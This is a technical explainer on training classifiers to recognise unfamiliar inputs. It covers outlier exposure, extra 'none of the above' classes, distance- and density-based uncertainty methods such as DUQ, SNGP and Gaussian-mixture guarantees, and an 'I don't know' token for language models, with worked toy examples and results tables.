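A confidence threshold can't make the three-site model abstain at x = 40, because nothing in its training lowered its confidence there. One remedy is to also train the classifier on unfamiliar inputs, which researchers call outliers. They have tried noise, photographs of other things, and images generated by a second network.

### An extra class or equal probabilities

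The most direct method is to add a class for outliers. A classifier for cats and dogs gets a third output, "none of the above", and every outlier in the training set has that label. The loss is still cross-entropy over all three classes.

Outlier exposure keeps the original list of classes and trains the network to give them equal probabilities on outliers. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, used this loss for classifiers:

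loss = average of −ln p(correct class) over familiar inputs + λ × average of −(1/K) × [ln p(1) + … + ln p(K)] over outliers

K is the number of classes, and λ sets how much the outliers count. With two classes, the outlier term for a single input is smallest when both probabilities are 0.5, where it equals 0.69. The curve fitted to the three sites would have an outlier term of 1.11 at x = 2 and 4.87 at x = 10, so training on outliers at those points would pull the curve towards 0.5.

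Hendrycks and colleagues trained finished classifiers a little longer with this loss. For the CIFAR classifiers, they took the outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of small pictures from the web, and removed every picture that also appears in CIFAR. They then measured how well confidence separated familiar inputs from inputs in datasets that the network had not seen in training.

| Training data | Outliers | AUROC before | AUROC after |
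|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Web images | 0.893 | 0.978 |
| CIFAR-100 | Web images | 0.731 | 0.879 |
| Photographs of scenes | Other photographs | 0.665 | 0.906 |
| Newsgroup posts | Wikipedia sentences | 0.827 | 0.977 |
| Film reviews | Wikipedia sentences | 0.616 | 0.893 |

The improvement extended to inputs very different from the outliers. For example, a house-number classifier trained with ordinary web images as outliers became better at flagging emojis.

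### What the two methods learn

Suppose n familiar inputs and m outliers lie near some point, and the network gives "none of the above" a probability q there. The part of the loss that depends on q is −m ln q − n ln(1 − q), which is smallest when q = m / (m + n). Training therefore pushes q toward the share of outliers among the training inputs near that point.

Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, derived what both methods would learn with unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible network. Let f be the share of familiar inputs at x, so that 1 − f is the share of outliers. Let p(k) be the probability of class k among the familiar inputs there. The outputs are then

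extra class: probability of class k = f × p(k), and probability of "none of the above" = 1 − f

outlier exposure: probability of class k = f × p(k) + (1 − f) / K

In the three-site example, we can add 300 outliers spread evenly from x = −10 to x = 10, or 15 per unit of length. Within half a unit of a site, there are 100 observations and 15 outliers, so outliers make up 15/115 = 0.13 of the points there.

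| x | Share of outliers | Extra class: class 1, class 0, none | Outlier exposure: class 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.13 | 0.852, 0.017, 0.130 | 0.917 |
| 0 | 0.13 | 0.435, 0.435, 0.130 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 0.5 |
| 40 | undefined | undetermined | undetermined |

With an extra class, the network's output shows that x = 0 is well supported and x = 2 is not. The output also depends on the number of observations, which the ordinary loss ignores. If there were 1,000 observations at x = 4 instead of 100, the probability of "none of the above" there would fall from 0.13 to about 0.015.

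But that probability depends just as much on how many outliers we chose to add. With 3,000 outliers instead of 300, it would be 0.6 near x = 4, and the classifier would answer "none of the above" at a site with 100 observations.

The answer at x = 2 is also questionable. A new case there may well belong to class 1 or class 0, and we only lack the data to say which. But the only training inputs in that region were outliers, so the classifier answers "none of the above", treating an under-sampled input as a novel one.

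Outlier exposure can't separate x = 0 from x = 2, since both get a probability of 0.5. Bitterwolf and colleagues illustrate this with a classifier that identifies which country issued a one-euro coin. One side of the coin is the same in every country, so the classifier should give every country an equal probability for a photograph of that side. If the outliers are poker chips, outlier exposure trains the classifier to give every country an equal probability for those too. A network with an extra class can easily tell the coins from the chips.

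### Beyond the range of the outliers

Neither loss contains a term for x = 40, so the network's output there is as arbitrary as it was without outliers. Suppose that from x = 5 to x = 10 the logit for "none of the above" is 6 above the logit for class 1, and that class 0 has negligible probability. The probability of "none of the above" is then 0.998. A hidden unit that outputs max(0, x − 10) is inactive on all 600 training inputs, so training never changes it. If its weight on the "none of the above" logit happens to start at −0.5, it lowers that logit by 15 at x = 40. The probability of "none of the above" then falls to about 0.0001, and class 1 gets nearly all the rest.

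With a single input, we can fix this by spreading the 300 outliers from −50 to 50. The share of outliers is then 1 at x = 40 and 0.03 near x = 4. This is why Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend outliers that cover the whole input space. But for images, no practical number of outliers or labels can cover the input space densely.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Training Confidence-calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples*, showed this problem even with two inputs. They trained small networks to separate two clusters of points near the centre of a square 100 units wide. A network trained with 100 outliers scattered over the whole square was still overconfident in areas around the clusters. When the 100 outliers were instead placed in a central square 40 units wide, the network was confident only near the clusters and gave roughly equal probabilities everywhere else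 in the large square. They concluded that outliers close to the familiar data are the most useful, because their effect may spread outwards.

That spread can't continue for ever in a ReLU network, whose confidence almost always approaches 1 far enough from the data.

### Similar methods, similar results

Bitterwolf and colleagues also trained several methods on CIFAR-10 with the same type of network, schedule and outliers. The outliers came from OpenImages, a large photograph collection. For each method, they set a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images and measured how many unfamiliar images it also accepted. The last column is an average over seven collections, two of which are noise.

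| Method | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | House numbers accepted | CIFAR-100 images accepted | Average accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, confidence | 95.2% | 48% | 60% | 53% |
| Outlier exposure, confidence | 95.1% | 10% | 54% | 15% |
| Extra class, probability of "none" | 95.2% | 2% | 72% | 19% |
| Extra class, largest other probability | 95.2% | 8% | 55% | 17% |

Hendrycks and colleagues had found an extra class less effective than outlier exposure. In this more closely matched comparison, the two performed about equally well, with neither consistently better across five combinations of training data and outliers. Bitterwolf and colleagues use the formulas above to explain this result. Both methods estimate the share of familiar inputs and the class probabilities, and differ only in how they combine them. They also show that two other approaches rank inputs in the same order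 as the extra class does. One trains a separate output to tell familiar inputs from outliers, and the other trains a score computed from the size of the logits.

These results describe the ideal solution, which a real network may never reach. In the table, the probability of "none of the above" was the best score for house numbers, but it was worse than an ordinary network's confidence for CIFAR-100 images, which look much like CIFAR-10 images. The largest probability among the ordinary classes reflects both whether the input looks like an outlier and whether it clearly fits a class, so this score depends less on the choice of outliers. Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend it as the safest option when it isn't known what kind of unfamiliar inputs the network will meet.

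Even so, every method in the table accepted more than half of the CIFAR-100 images.

### Which outliers to use

In one experiment, Lee and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with house numbers as outliers. At a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images, its detection rate for house numbers rose from 14% to almost 100%, but its rate for two collections of photographs it had not seen fell from about 14% to about 10%. When they instead trained a house-number classifier with CIFAR-10 images as outliers, its detection rate for the same two collections rose from just under 50% to 100%.

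Images of house numbers look alike, so a network can learn to recognise them without learning to recognise other unfamiliar images. Hendrycks and colleagues found that variety mattered more than quantity. They trained CIFAR-10 classifiers with outliers from some of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100 and measured average precision, which is the share of flagged images that are unfamiliar, averaged over thresholds. This was 78.5% with ten outlier classes, 85.1% with 30 and 85.3% with 50. Using only 50,000 of the 80 million web images made almost no difference.

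Training on outliers that are too easy to recognise can also fail. When Hendrycks and colleagues added noise to training images and used the results as outliers, the network memorised the noise pattern and became no better at detecting other unfamiliar images. With text, they had to make the outliers more similar to the training data, because otherwise the network could tell them apart by superficial cues. However, concentrating on the most difficult outliers made the network slightly worse at detecting noise.

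Lee and colleagues proposed generating suitable outliers automatically with a generative adversarial network, in which a generator produces images and a discriminator learns to tell them from real ones. Normally, training rewards the generator only for images that the discriminator mistakes for real. Lee and colleagues also rewarded it for images to which the classifier gives nearly equal class probabilities. Together, these goals push the generated images towards the edge of the familiar data, where they still look realistic but don't clearly belong to any class. Training alternates between the generator and the classifier, which learns to give the generated images equal probabilities.

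With this method, a CIFAR-10 classifier detected 39% of unfamiliar scene photographs, up from 14%, and a house-number classifier detected 99%, up from 46%. However, Lee and colleagues adjusted the method separately for each kind of unfamiliar image. When Hendrycks and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment with one network for all kinds of unfamiliar image, the generated outliers raised the average AUROC only from 0.881 to 0.896. Further training with real web images raised it to 0.972.

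### Training on noise and adversarial noise

Hein and colleagues chose noise as their outliers so that they would not have to guess which photographs a classifier might be given. In each training step, half of the images showed the classes being learned, and half were the same kinds of blurred noise as in their tests. The loss penalised the highest class probability on each noise image, and that probability is lowest when all the classes are equally probable. They called this method confidence enhancing data augmentation (CEDA).

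Their second scheme, adversarial confidence enhanced training (ACET), adds a 40-step search that turns each noise image into adversarial noise. They then train the network to lower its confidence on that noise. The table shows the mean confidence of their CIFAR-10 networks.

| Test images | Ordinary training | CEDA | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.949 | 0.946 | 0.948 |
| Noise | 0.825 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
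| Adversarial noise | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.112 |
| House numbers | 0.800 | 0.327 | 0.263 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.764 | 0.761 | 0.764 |

CEDA reduced confidence on plain noise to 0.1, the lowest possible with ten classes, but small changes to the noise brought it back to 0.985. ACET prevented this even when the test used 200 search steps instead of 40. Neither scheme lowered accuracy on familiar images by more than a fraction of a percentage point.

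Both schemes also lowered confidence on house numbers, which are not noise, but had almost no effect on CIFAR-100 images. Hein and colleagues suggest that confidence is harder to lower on images whose structure resembles that of the training data. The MNIST networks showed the same pattern. ACET reduced mean confidence from 0.654 to 0.239 on pictures of clothing, but only from 0.821 to 0.752 on handwritten letters.

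Training on noise didn't remove the effect of scaling either. Hein and colleagues had to multiply noise images by a median factor of 45.3 before the CIFAR-10 network reached 99.9% confidence, up from 8.1 after ordinary training. For the CIFAR-100 network, the median stayed at 9.9. When they clipped the scaled images to valid pixel values, though, the CIFAR-10 network assigned more than 95% confidence to only 3.4% of them, compared with 99.9% of them after ordinary training.

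### Penalising the volume a class claims

The volume penalty that Alex Turner proposed in the forum post *Open-Category Classification* would limit the known classes without any outliers. The full loss has three parts:

total loss = classification loss + λ₁ × complexity of the classifier + λ₂ × penalty for the volume assigned to known classes

The complexity term penalizes drawing a tiny, contorted region around each training example. As more examples fall outside the classifier's region, the classification loss grows until the region expands to include them.

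A commenter considered multiplying the volume by the classification loss, but realized that a classifier could then bring the product to zero by labelling everything "unknown", which makes the volume zero. If the terms are added instead, such a classifier still has a high loss because it misclassifies every training example.

If x can range from −50 to 50 in the three-site example, the fitted curve assigns the whole range to known classes. A classifier that assigned them only a one-unit-wide interval around each site would give them 3% of the range. The penalty therefore favours "unknown" at x = 40, even though the training set has no outliers there.

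The volume assigned to the known classes is the chance that a randomly chosen point falls in one of them, so penalising it is like training on an unlimited number of outliers spread evenly over the space. For images, this has the same weakness as training on noise. The post acknowledges that random images would be uninformative, and Bitterwolf and colleagues see no reason for learning to separate photographs from uniform noise to help with photographs of other things.

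This is why the post suggests using a compressed representation of the images. Volume in many dimensions lies mostly near a region's outer surface, so locating that surface would be enough, but the number of points to check still grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. The compression must also leave room for unfamiliar images, or it could place them in the region of a known class.

In a discussion of an earlier draft, a reader pointed out that many training sets already include "none of the above" examples. Turner replied that such examples limit a class only in the directions in which they vary, and that nothing makes "unknown" the default elsewhere. The reader suggested generating images around the edge of the class and paying people to label them. For instance, if the shaggiest training image is a dog, one could generate shaggier and shaggier images until people no longer see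 a dog. With enough varied examples, this might limit the class in every direction, although the reader conceded that it wouldn't deal with deliberately misleading images.

### Where training on outliers fails

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested how far an extra class generalises. They trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines from CIFAR-100, with pictures of cups and skyscrapers as examples of "none of the above". They then showed it the other 96 classes. The network rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but often failed to reject hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than like cups or skyscrapers.

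Two outlier classes are very few. Hendrycks and colleagues saw gains between ten and 30 classes, which suggests that a broader selection would have done better. Li and colleagues argue that a broader selection doesn't solve the problem, because people often can't predict what a system will encounter. A self-driving car will encounter unfamiliar things, but they will be different each time. Li and colleagues conclude that an extra class works only if its examples have something in common and represent the unfamiliar inputs that will appear in use. This is part of their broader argument that classifiers are the wrong tool for detecting unfamiliar inputs.

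Outlier exposure can also make a classifier worse at recognising familiar things in unfamiliar conditions. Researchers call this change in conditions a covariate shift. For example, users generally want a classifier to recognise a dog even in a blurred photograph or a cartoon. Li and colleagues trained one network on CIFAR-10 in the usual way and another with outlier exposure. Outlier exposure lowered accuracy by over 10% on their tests with covariate shifts. It improved detection on most of the datasets with new classes, but not on MNIST digits, which look very different from the photographs used as outliers.

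A likely reason for the lower accuracy is that a blurred or stylised dog shares some features with the outliers. Training pushes the class probabilities for such features towards equality, so small differences decide which class gets the highest probability.

Li and colleagues report that accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images also fell significantly, whereas Bitterwolf and colleagues found a difference of only 0.1 percentage points. The two groups used different networks and outliers, so the loss of accuracy may depend on the training set-up. Bitterwolf and colleagues' finding doesn't contradict Li and colleagues' main result, because accuracy on ordinary test images doesn't measure whether a network still classifies images accurately under covariate shifts.

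### An "I don't know" token for language models

Cohen, Dobler and colleagues (2024), in *I Don't Know*, gave language models an extra class in the form of a new token meaning "I don't know". They didn't collect outliers. Instead, they continued training existing models on ordinary text and used the models' own wrong predictions as examples of ignorance. When a model's most probable next token is wrong, part of the training target moves from the correct token to the new one:

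share moved = 0.5 × (1 − probability of the correct token / highest probability of any token)

Suppose a model is predicting the token after "Paris is the capital of", and gives "Germany" a probability of 0.5 and "France" 0.2. The share of the target moved from "France" to "I don't know" is 0.5 × (1 − 0.2 / 0.5) = 0.3, so the target becomes 0.7 for "France" and 0.3 for "I don't know". If "France" is already the most probable token, the target stays entirely on "France", and an extra term in the loss penalises any probability the model gives to "I don't know".

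Cohen and colleagues tested Mistral-7B, a model with about 7 billion parameters, before and after training it with the new token. The test used factual questions rewritten as incomplete sentences. On TriviaQA, the original model completed 52% correctly and 48% wrongly. The trained model also completed 52% correctly, but it completed only about 20% wrongly and declined to answer the rest. On PopQA, training reduced wrong answers from 64.5% to about 6%, but it also reduced correct ones from 35.5% to 20.5%. Applying a confidence threshold to the original model gave almost the same share of correct answers on PopQA as the training did, but about twice as many wrong ones.

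The factor of 0.5 keeps "I don't know" from becoming a better answer than the correct token. When Cohen and colleagues left out this limit and the extra penalty, the models learned to predict "I don't know" almost every time. Even with both, training failed for the two smallest models (70 million and 160 million parameters), and their predictions became nearly uniform.

The method needs further training on about a billion tokens, but no labels beyond the text itself. Like Barnes's abstention training, it teaches a model when its predictions tend to be wrong on data similar to its training data. The loss still has no term for kinds of text missing from that data.

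## Measuring distance from the training data

Training on outliers lowers a classifier's confidence only where the outliers lie and perhaps nearby. Another approach is to measure how far an input lies from the training data and lower the classifier's confidence as that distance grows. This requires a way to compare two inputs and a scale for deciding when they are far apart.

### Units that fade with distance

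A radial basis function (RBF) unit outputs exp(−g(x − c)²), where c is the unit's centre and g sets how quickly the output falls as x moves away from c. The output is 1 at the centre and almost zero far away, whereas a ReLU unit's output can grow without limit.

We can fit the three-site example with two such units, centred at −4 and 4, with output weights −w and w. The logit of class 1 is then

w × [exp(−g(x − 4)²) − exp(−g(x + 4)²)]

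This is zero at x = 0 for every g, and we can always choose w so that the probability at x = 4 is 0.98. Every choice of g therefore fits all three sites exactly, with the same loss of 0.296 as the straight line. We explain the table's last column below.

| g | w | x = 2 | x = 4 | x = 10 | x = 40 | Distance that guarantees 0.49 to 0.51 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.89 | 0.63 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 3.5 |
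| 0.05 | 4.06 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.66 | 0.50 | 11 |
| 0.0001 | 610 | 0.875 | 0.98 | 0.99994 | almost 1 | 332 |

The theorem by Hein and colleagues on RBF networks also states how far from the training data an input must be for the class probabilities to be nearly equal. Suppose there are K classes and the nearest training point is a distance r away. Every class probability is within ε of 1/K if

r² ≥ (1/g) × ln(A / ln(1 + Kε))

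To find A, we add up the absolute differences between the output weights for each pair of classes and take the largest total. With g = 0.5, A is 2 × 3.89 = 7.78, so the probability is between 0.49 and 0.51 at any point more than 3.5 units from the nearest site. With g = 0.0001, the guarantee applies only beyond 332 units, and at x = 40 the network is as overconfident as the straight line.

The theorem doesn't apply at x = 2, which is too close to the data. The probability there depends on g, and we can't determine which g is right from the loss or from new cases from the same three sites. Training with weight decay would avoid g = 0.0001 because that value requires a large w, but the penalty on w has nothing to do with how cases at x = 2 behave.

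An output of 0.5 at x = 40 also looks the same as the well-supported 0.5 at x = 0. *Radial Prediction Layers* avoids this by not requiring the class probabilities to sum to one. Each class has a prototype, and the probability of the class falls exponentially with the input's distance from that prototype in the network's last layer. If an input is far from every prototype, all the probabilities are close to zero. A network trained this way on some of the ImageNet classes had low confidence on images from the classes left out.

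### From pixels to features

Distance between raw images is a poor measure of how much they differ in content. Suppose an image shows a vertical stroke, one pixel wide and 20 pixels tall, with pixel values of 1 on a background of 0. If we move the stroke one pixel sideways, 40 pixels change and the Euclidean distance from the original is √40 ≈ 6.3. If we erase the stroke, only 20 pixels change and the distance is about 4.5, so the blank image is closer to the original than the shifted stroke is.

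Most methods therefore measure distance between features, which change less when an object moves. A common choice is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures distance relative to how much the features vary in each direction. We calculate the average feature vector μ of each class and a covariance matrix Σ, which describes the spread of the features around those averages. The score for an input with features h is the smallest value, over all classes, of

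(h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)

A nearest-neighbour method instead compares the input with individual training examples. We can see the difference in the three-site example by using x itself as the only feature. The average x is 2.56 in class 1 and −2.56 in class 0, and the variance within each class is 4.11.

| x | Distance to the nearest observation | Mahalanobis score |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 1.59 |
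| 2 | 2 | 0.08 |
| 40 | 36 | 341 |

Both methods flag x = 40. But the Mahalanobis score makes x = 2 look the most familiar of the four, because it is close to the average of class 1, even though no observation lies there. This is less of a problem when each class's features form a single compact cluster, as they often do in a trained network.

Neighbours can also show whether the training examples support a particular answer. *How to know when machine learning does not know* (Papernot and Frosst) describes a method that finds an input's nearest training examples in every layer of a network. For each class, it counts the neighbours with a different label and compares this count with the counts for held-out examples. The resulting "credibility" is high if the neighbours agree as much as they usually do for the held-out examples. When a network trained on MNIST digits was tested on letters in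 computer fonts, its softmax confidence was often medium or high, but its credibility was low throughout.

This method uses the labels of the neighbours but not their distances. If x is the only layer in the three-site example, the 100 nearest neighbours of x = 40 are the observations at x = 4, 98 of which belong to class 1, so x = 40 gets the same credibility as x = 4. The method works on images when the neighbours of an unfamiliar image have different labels or change from layer to layer.

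### Feature collapse

A network's features can help identify an unfamiliar input only if they differ from the features of familiar inputs. Ordinary training does not push a network to preserve differences that don't help it distinguish its training classes. Li and colleagues trained a network on photographs of airplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. The dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with the cats' features, and the Mahalanobis score separated dogs from familiar images with an AUROC of only 0.537.

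Researchers call this feature collapse: inputs that differ in ways that matter end up with nearly the same features. van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network*, tried to prevent it with a method called deterministic uncertainty quantification (DUQ). DUQ replaces the softmax layer with one RBF score per class:

score of class c = exp(−‖W_c h − e_c‖² / (2nσ²))

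W_c is a matrix of trained weights, e_c is the centre of the class, n is the number of entries in e_c, and σ sets the width. Training pushes the score of the correct class towards 1 and the other scores towards 0. Each centre is a running average of the transformed features of its class. The class with the largest score is the answer. If even that score is low, the input is far from every class.

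To discourage collapse, DUQ adds a penalty to the loss:

λ × [‖gradient of the summed scores with respect to the input‖² − 1]²

The two-sided penalty grows if the scores change too quickly as the input changes, or if they hardly change. In a two-dimensional test, a network trained with a penalty on only rapid changes was still confident far from the data. Van Amersfoort and colleagues call their explanation of the two-sided penalty speculative. At any input, the penalty acts only in the direction in which the summed scores change fastest, so the features could still collapse in every other direction.

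The penalty nevertheless made a large difference on CIFAR-10. The network's AUROC for separating CIFAR-10 images from house numbers was 0.861 without the penalty and 0.927 with it. An ordinary network's softmax output scored 0.906. The penalty lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 94.2% to 93.2%.

The training data don't always show which differences a network should preserve. In an example from van Amersfoort and colleagues, two inputs are normally between about −3 and 3, and only the first helps predict the label. A new case has values of 1 and 1,000. If both are medical measurements, a doctor would want to know about the second. If the second is the temperature on a distant planet, the classifier should ignore it, even though the training data are the same.

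The width σ raises the same problem as g in the three-site example. In the two-dimensional test, changing σ had no effect on accuracy, but only small values gave sensible uncertainty estimates. For the image datasets, van Amersfoort and colleagues chose σ = 0.1 because it gave the highest accuracy on held-out familiar images, but acknowledged that it might not be the best value for detecting unfamiliar ones. Hofman and colleagues also used 0.1 for DUQ in their 2026 comparison.

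DUQ was also hard to train on larger problems. *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* (2022) reports that training failed to produce a reasonable model on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet until spectral normalisation replaced the gradient penalty. *A provable control of sensitivity of neural networks through a direct parameterization* (2024) instead replaces DUQ's feature extractor with a network whose architecture limits how much it can stretch or shrink distances.

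### Spectral normalisation and SNGP

Many modern networks consist of residual blocks, which add a correction to their input: h(x) = x + r(x). Suppose the correction changes by at most α times the change in the input, with α below 1. The block then multiplies the distance between two inputs by at least 1 − α and at most 1 + α, so it can't map different inputs to the same point. Spectral normalisation enforces this limit by scaling down any weight matrix that could stretch a vector too much.

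The guarantee weakens with depth. With α = 0.5, ten blocks could shrink a distance to a thousandth of its original size or make it 58 times as large. The guarantee also requires the input and the features to have the same number of dimensions, but most classifiers compress their inputs. Liu, Padhy and colleagues (2022), in *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness*, therefore aim to preserve distances only approximately. They warn that a very strict limit would make each block do little more than copy its input.

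An ordinary output layer's confidence depends on distance from the decision boundaries, not from the training data, so preserving distance in the features isn't enough. Liu et al. (2020) proposed replacing that layer with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions, in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*. For each input, the Gaussian process gives an average logit and a variance that grows with distance from the training features. The combination of distance-preserving features and a Gaussian process output layer is called the spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process (SNGP).

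An exact Gaussian process compares every pair of training examples, which takes too long on large datasets. SNGP approximates it in five steps:

1. During training, spectral normalisation limits how much each residual block can stretch distances.
2. A layer with fixed random weights W and biases b turns the features h into D numbers, φ = √(2/D) × cos(b − Wh). For two inputs, the dot product of these vectors is approximately exp(−‖h − h′‖²/2), which is an RBF unit with g = 0.5.
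3. The logit is β · φ. Backpropagation trains β and the earlier layers on the cross-entropy loss, plus a penalty on the size of β.
4. In the last pass through the training data, the algorithm builds a matrix. For two classes, it starts with the identity matrix and adds p(1 − p)φφᵀ for each training example, where p is the predicted probability of class 1.
5. For a new input, the inverse Σ of this matrix gives the variance of the logit, φᵀΣφ. The final probability is an average over the plausible logits, so a large variance moves it towards 0.5.

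An exact Gaussian process with x as its only feature shows what these steps approximate. Before any data, the logit has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. After the 300 observations, the variances are:

| x | Variance of the logit, g = 0.5 | Variance of the logit, g = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| 0 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.97 | 0.13 |
| 40 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The variance distinguishes x = 0 from x = 40, although both have a probability of 0.5. It is higher at x = 4 than at x = 0 because observations constrain the logit less when the probability is close to 0 or 1. At x = 2, the variance is almost as high as it was before any data were observed if g is 0.5, but low if g is 0.05. SNGP fixes g at 0.5 but lets training stretch or shrink the features, which has the same effect as changing g.

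Liu and colleagues compared versions of the network on two crescent-shaped classes in the plane. The version with only spectral normalisation was still confident far from the data. The version with only the Gaussian process layer was still confident in some areas without data, because its features had collapsed. Only the version that combined the two had low confidence away from both crescents.

A related method, deep deterministic uncertainty (DDU), keeps the softmax layer and fits a Gaussian distribution to the spectrally normalised features of each class. According to *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), DDU measures aleatoric uncertainty by the entropy of the softmax output and epistemic uncertainty by the density of the features. The survey adds that single-network methods like these can't represent several distinct explanations of the same data. It also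 cites tests by Postels and colleagues (2022), who found that the reliability of these methods depends on the network's architecture and training. The results in *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* are consistent with that finding. When detecting house numbers, DUQ scored 88.7 ± 6.3, while DDU scored 89.6 ± 1.6.

### What an oracle can find in the features

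When a distance score misses an unfamiliar image, either the features don't contain the relevant difference or the score doesn't give it enough weight. Li and colleagues separated these two causes with an oracle, a detector trained on labelled examples of the unfamiliar images. For each of four networks trained on ImageNet, they trained a linear classifier on the network's features to tell ImageNet images from a particular set of unfamiliar images, then tested it on new images from both sets.

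Even this oracle made mistakes on difficult sets, such as photographs of object classes missing from ImageNet. Li and colleagues treat its remaining error as irreducible for any method that uses the same features, which is slightly too strong because a nonlinear classifier might find differences that a linear one misses. But such a classifier would also need labelled examples of the unfamiliar images, which a real detector doesn't have.

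To measure the effect of irrelevant features, they found the directions in which familiar and unfamiliar images varied most and kept between 32 and 256 of them, choosing the number that gave the best Mahalanobis result. This raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. For the two vision transformers, it closed nearly all the gap between the Mahalanobis score and the oracle. Much of the useful information was already in the features, but differences in irrelevant directions had obscured it.

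The best directions depended on what the detector had to detect. Directions chosen for the missing object classes improved detection of those classes but made the same network worse at detecting textures and photographs of plants and animals. Two methods that try to find the relevant directions using only familiar images gave the vision transformers little or no improvement. Detection improved slowly with network size, and the oracle's error on the missing object classes was still above 5% for a very large network trained on images from across the internet.

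### Density with a guarantee

Density is closely related to distance. A density model estimates how many training examples to expect per unit of volume around an input, so it reflects both how many examples are nearby and how close they are. Bishop's 1994 novelty measure was a density estimate built from radial basis functions. *Radial Prediction Layers* notes that such estimates typically don't scale to inputs with many dimensions.

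Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards Neural Networks That Provably Know When They Don't Know*, used two density models, one of familiar images and one of outliers, to control a ReLU network's confidence. The outliers came from the same collection of web images that Hendrycks and colleagues had used. The density models explicitly calculate f, the familiar images' share of the combined density at an input x. The classifier's probability for class k is then f × p(k) + (1 − f)/K, where p(k) is the network's own softmax probability and K is the number of classes. Outlier exposure would learn the same function under ideal conditions. Liu and colleagues later argued for this form on the grounds that equal probabilities give the smallest worst-case loss if the labels of unfamiliar inputs could follow any pattern. They add that this is too cautious when an unfamiliar input is related to a known class,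 such as a pickup truck shown to a classifier trained to recognize trucks.

Each density is a sum of Gaussian curves, and every outlier curve must be wider than every familiar one. Far from the data, both densities shrink towards zero, but the familiar density shrinks much faster, so f goes to zero.

In the three-site example, we can use three familiar curves with a standard deviation of 1, one at each site, and a single outlier curve centred at 0 with a standard deviation of 10. If we expect equal numbers of familiar inputs and outliers, the results are:

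| x | Network alone | f | Combined probability of class 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.875 | 0.48 | 0.68 |
| 40 | almost 1 | practically 0 | 0.50 |

The network is still almost certain at x = 40, but its answer no longer has any weight. The drawback is lower confidence at x = 4, though we could make this drop smaller by assuming that outliers are rarer. At x = 2, the result again depends on the width we choose for the curves.

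Meinke and Hein proved that for any small ε, there is a distance from the training data beyond which no class receives a probability above (1 + ε)/K. They also give a formula for that distance. Hein and colleagues had called such a result for neural networks an important open problem. The proof uses the bound

class probability ≤ (1/K) × [1 + ((K − 1)/λ) × familiar density / outlier density]

where λ is the expected number of outliers per familiar input. Because the bound depends only on the two densities, it holds whatever the network's logits are.

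A similar bound covers every image within a given distance of a starting image. Meinke and Hein started with 200 images of random noise and found the largest region around each in which their classifier's confidence was guaranteed to stay below 1.1 times the minimum, or 11% with ten classes. They then searched the same regions for images that other methods would wrongly score as familiar. For outlier exposure and the Mahalanobis score, the search succeeded from every starting image with all five training sets, finding images that scored as more familiar than at least half of the real test images. For ACET, which trains on adversarial noise, the search succeeded at most 3.5% of the time.

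With the guarantee, the error rate rose only slightly on CIFAR-10, from 5.6% to 5.8%, but on CIFAR-100 it rose from 23.3% to 25.9%. The guarantee applies to inputs that are far from the training data, as measured by a distance between pixel values that is adjusted for how the training images vary, so it may not cover an ordinary photograph of an unknown object. Meinke and Hein measured an AUROC of 0.942 for their method at separating CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100 images, and 0.953 for outlier exposure, which has no guarantee.

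### When unfamiliar images look more probable

Meinke and Hein chose Gaussian curves because they could control the density far from the data. Deep generative models, which learn to produce new images like those in their training set, describe images much better but offer no such control. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018), Nalisnick and colleagues reported that these models can assign higher likelihoods to unfamiliar images than to familiar ones. For example, models trained on CIFAR-10 assigned higher likelihoods to images of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images.

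One explanation is that normalising flows, generative models that calculate an exact density for each image, tend to learn how neighbouring pixels relate to each other more than what the image shows. Li and colleagues found a similar problem in a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise. Although the model was trained only on ImageNet, it often reconstructed noisy pictures of textures accurately. Its loss was very poor at detecting textures, though it worked reasonably well for photographs of plants and animals.

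Another explanation applies even to a perfect density model. Suppose an image has 784 pixel values, each drawn independently from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The all-zero image has the highest density, but we would practically never see an image like it, because almost every image drawn from this distribution lies about √784 = 28 units away from it.

Researchers have tested whether an image is typical, meaning that it belongs to a region that contains most of the probability. Li and colleagues object that the result depends on which property we check. For example, the all-zero image is very unusual in its distance from zero, but its average pixel value is exactly what we would expect.

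They also show that a better density model can be a worse detector. Suppose familiar values follow a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and unfamiliar values follow one with mean 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. Scoring values by the correct density of the familiar data makes −2 and 2 equally suspicious and gives an AUROC of 0.855. A model that wrongly places the familiar mean far below zero gives larger values more suspicious scores, and its AUROC is 0.921. It fits the familiar data poorly but detects better because these unfamiliar values happen to be larger than most familiar ones.

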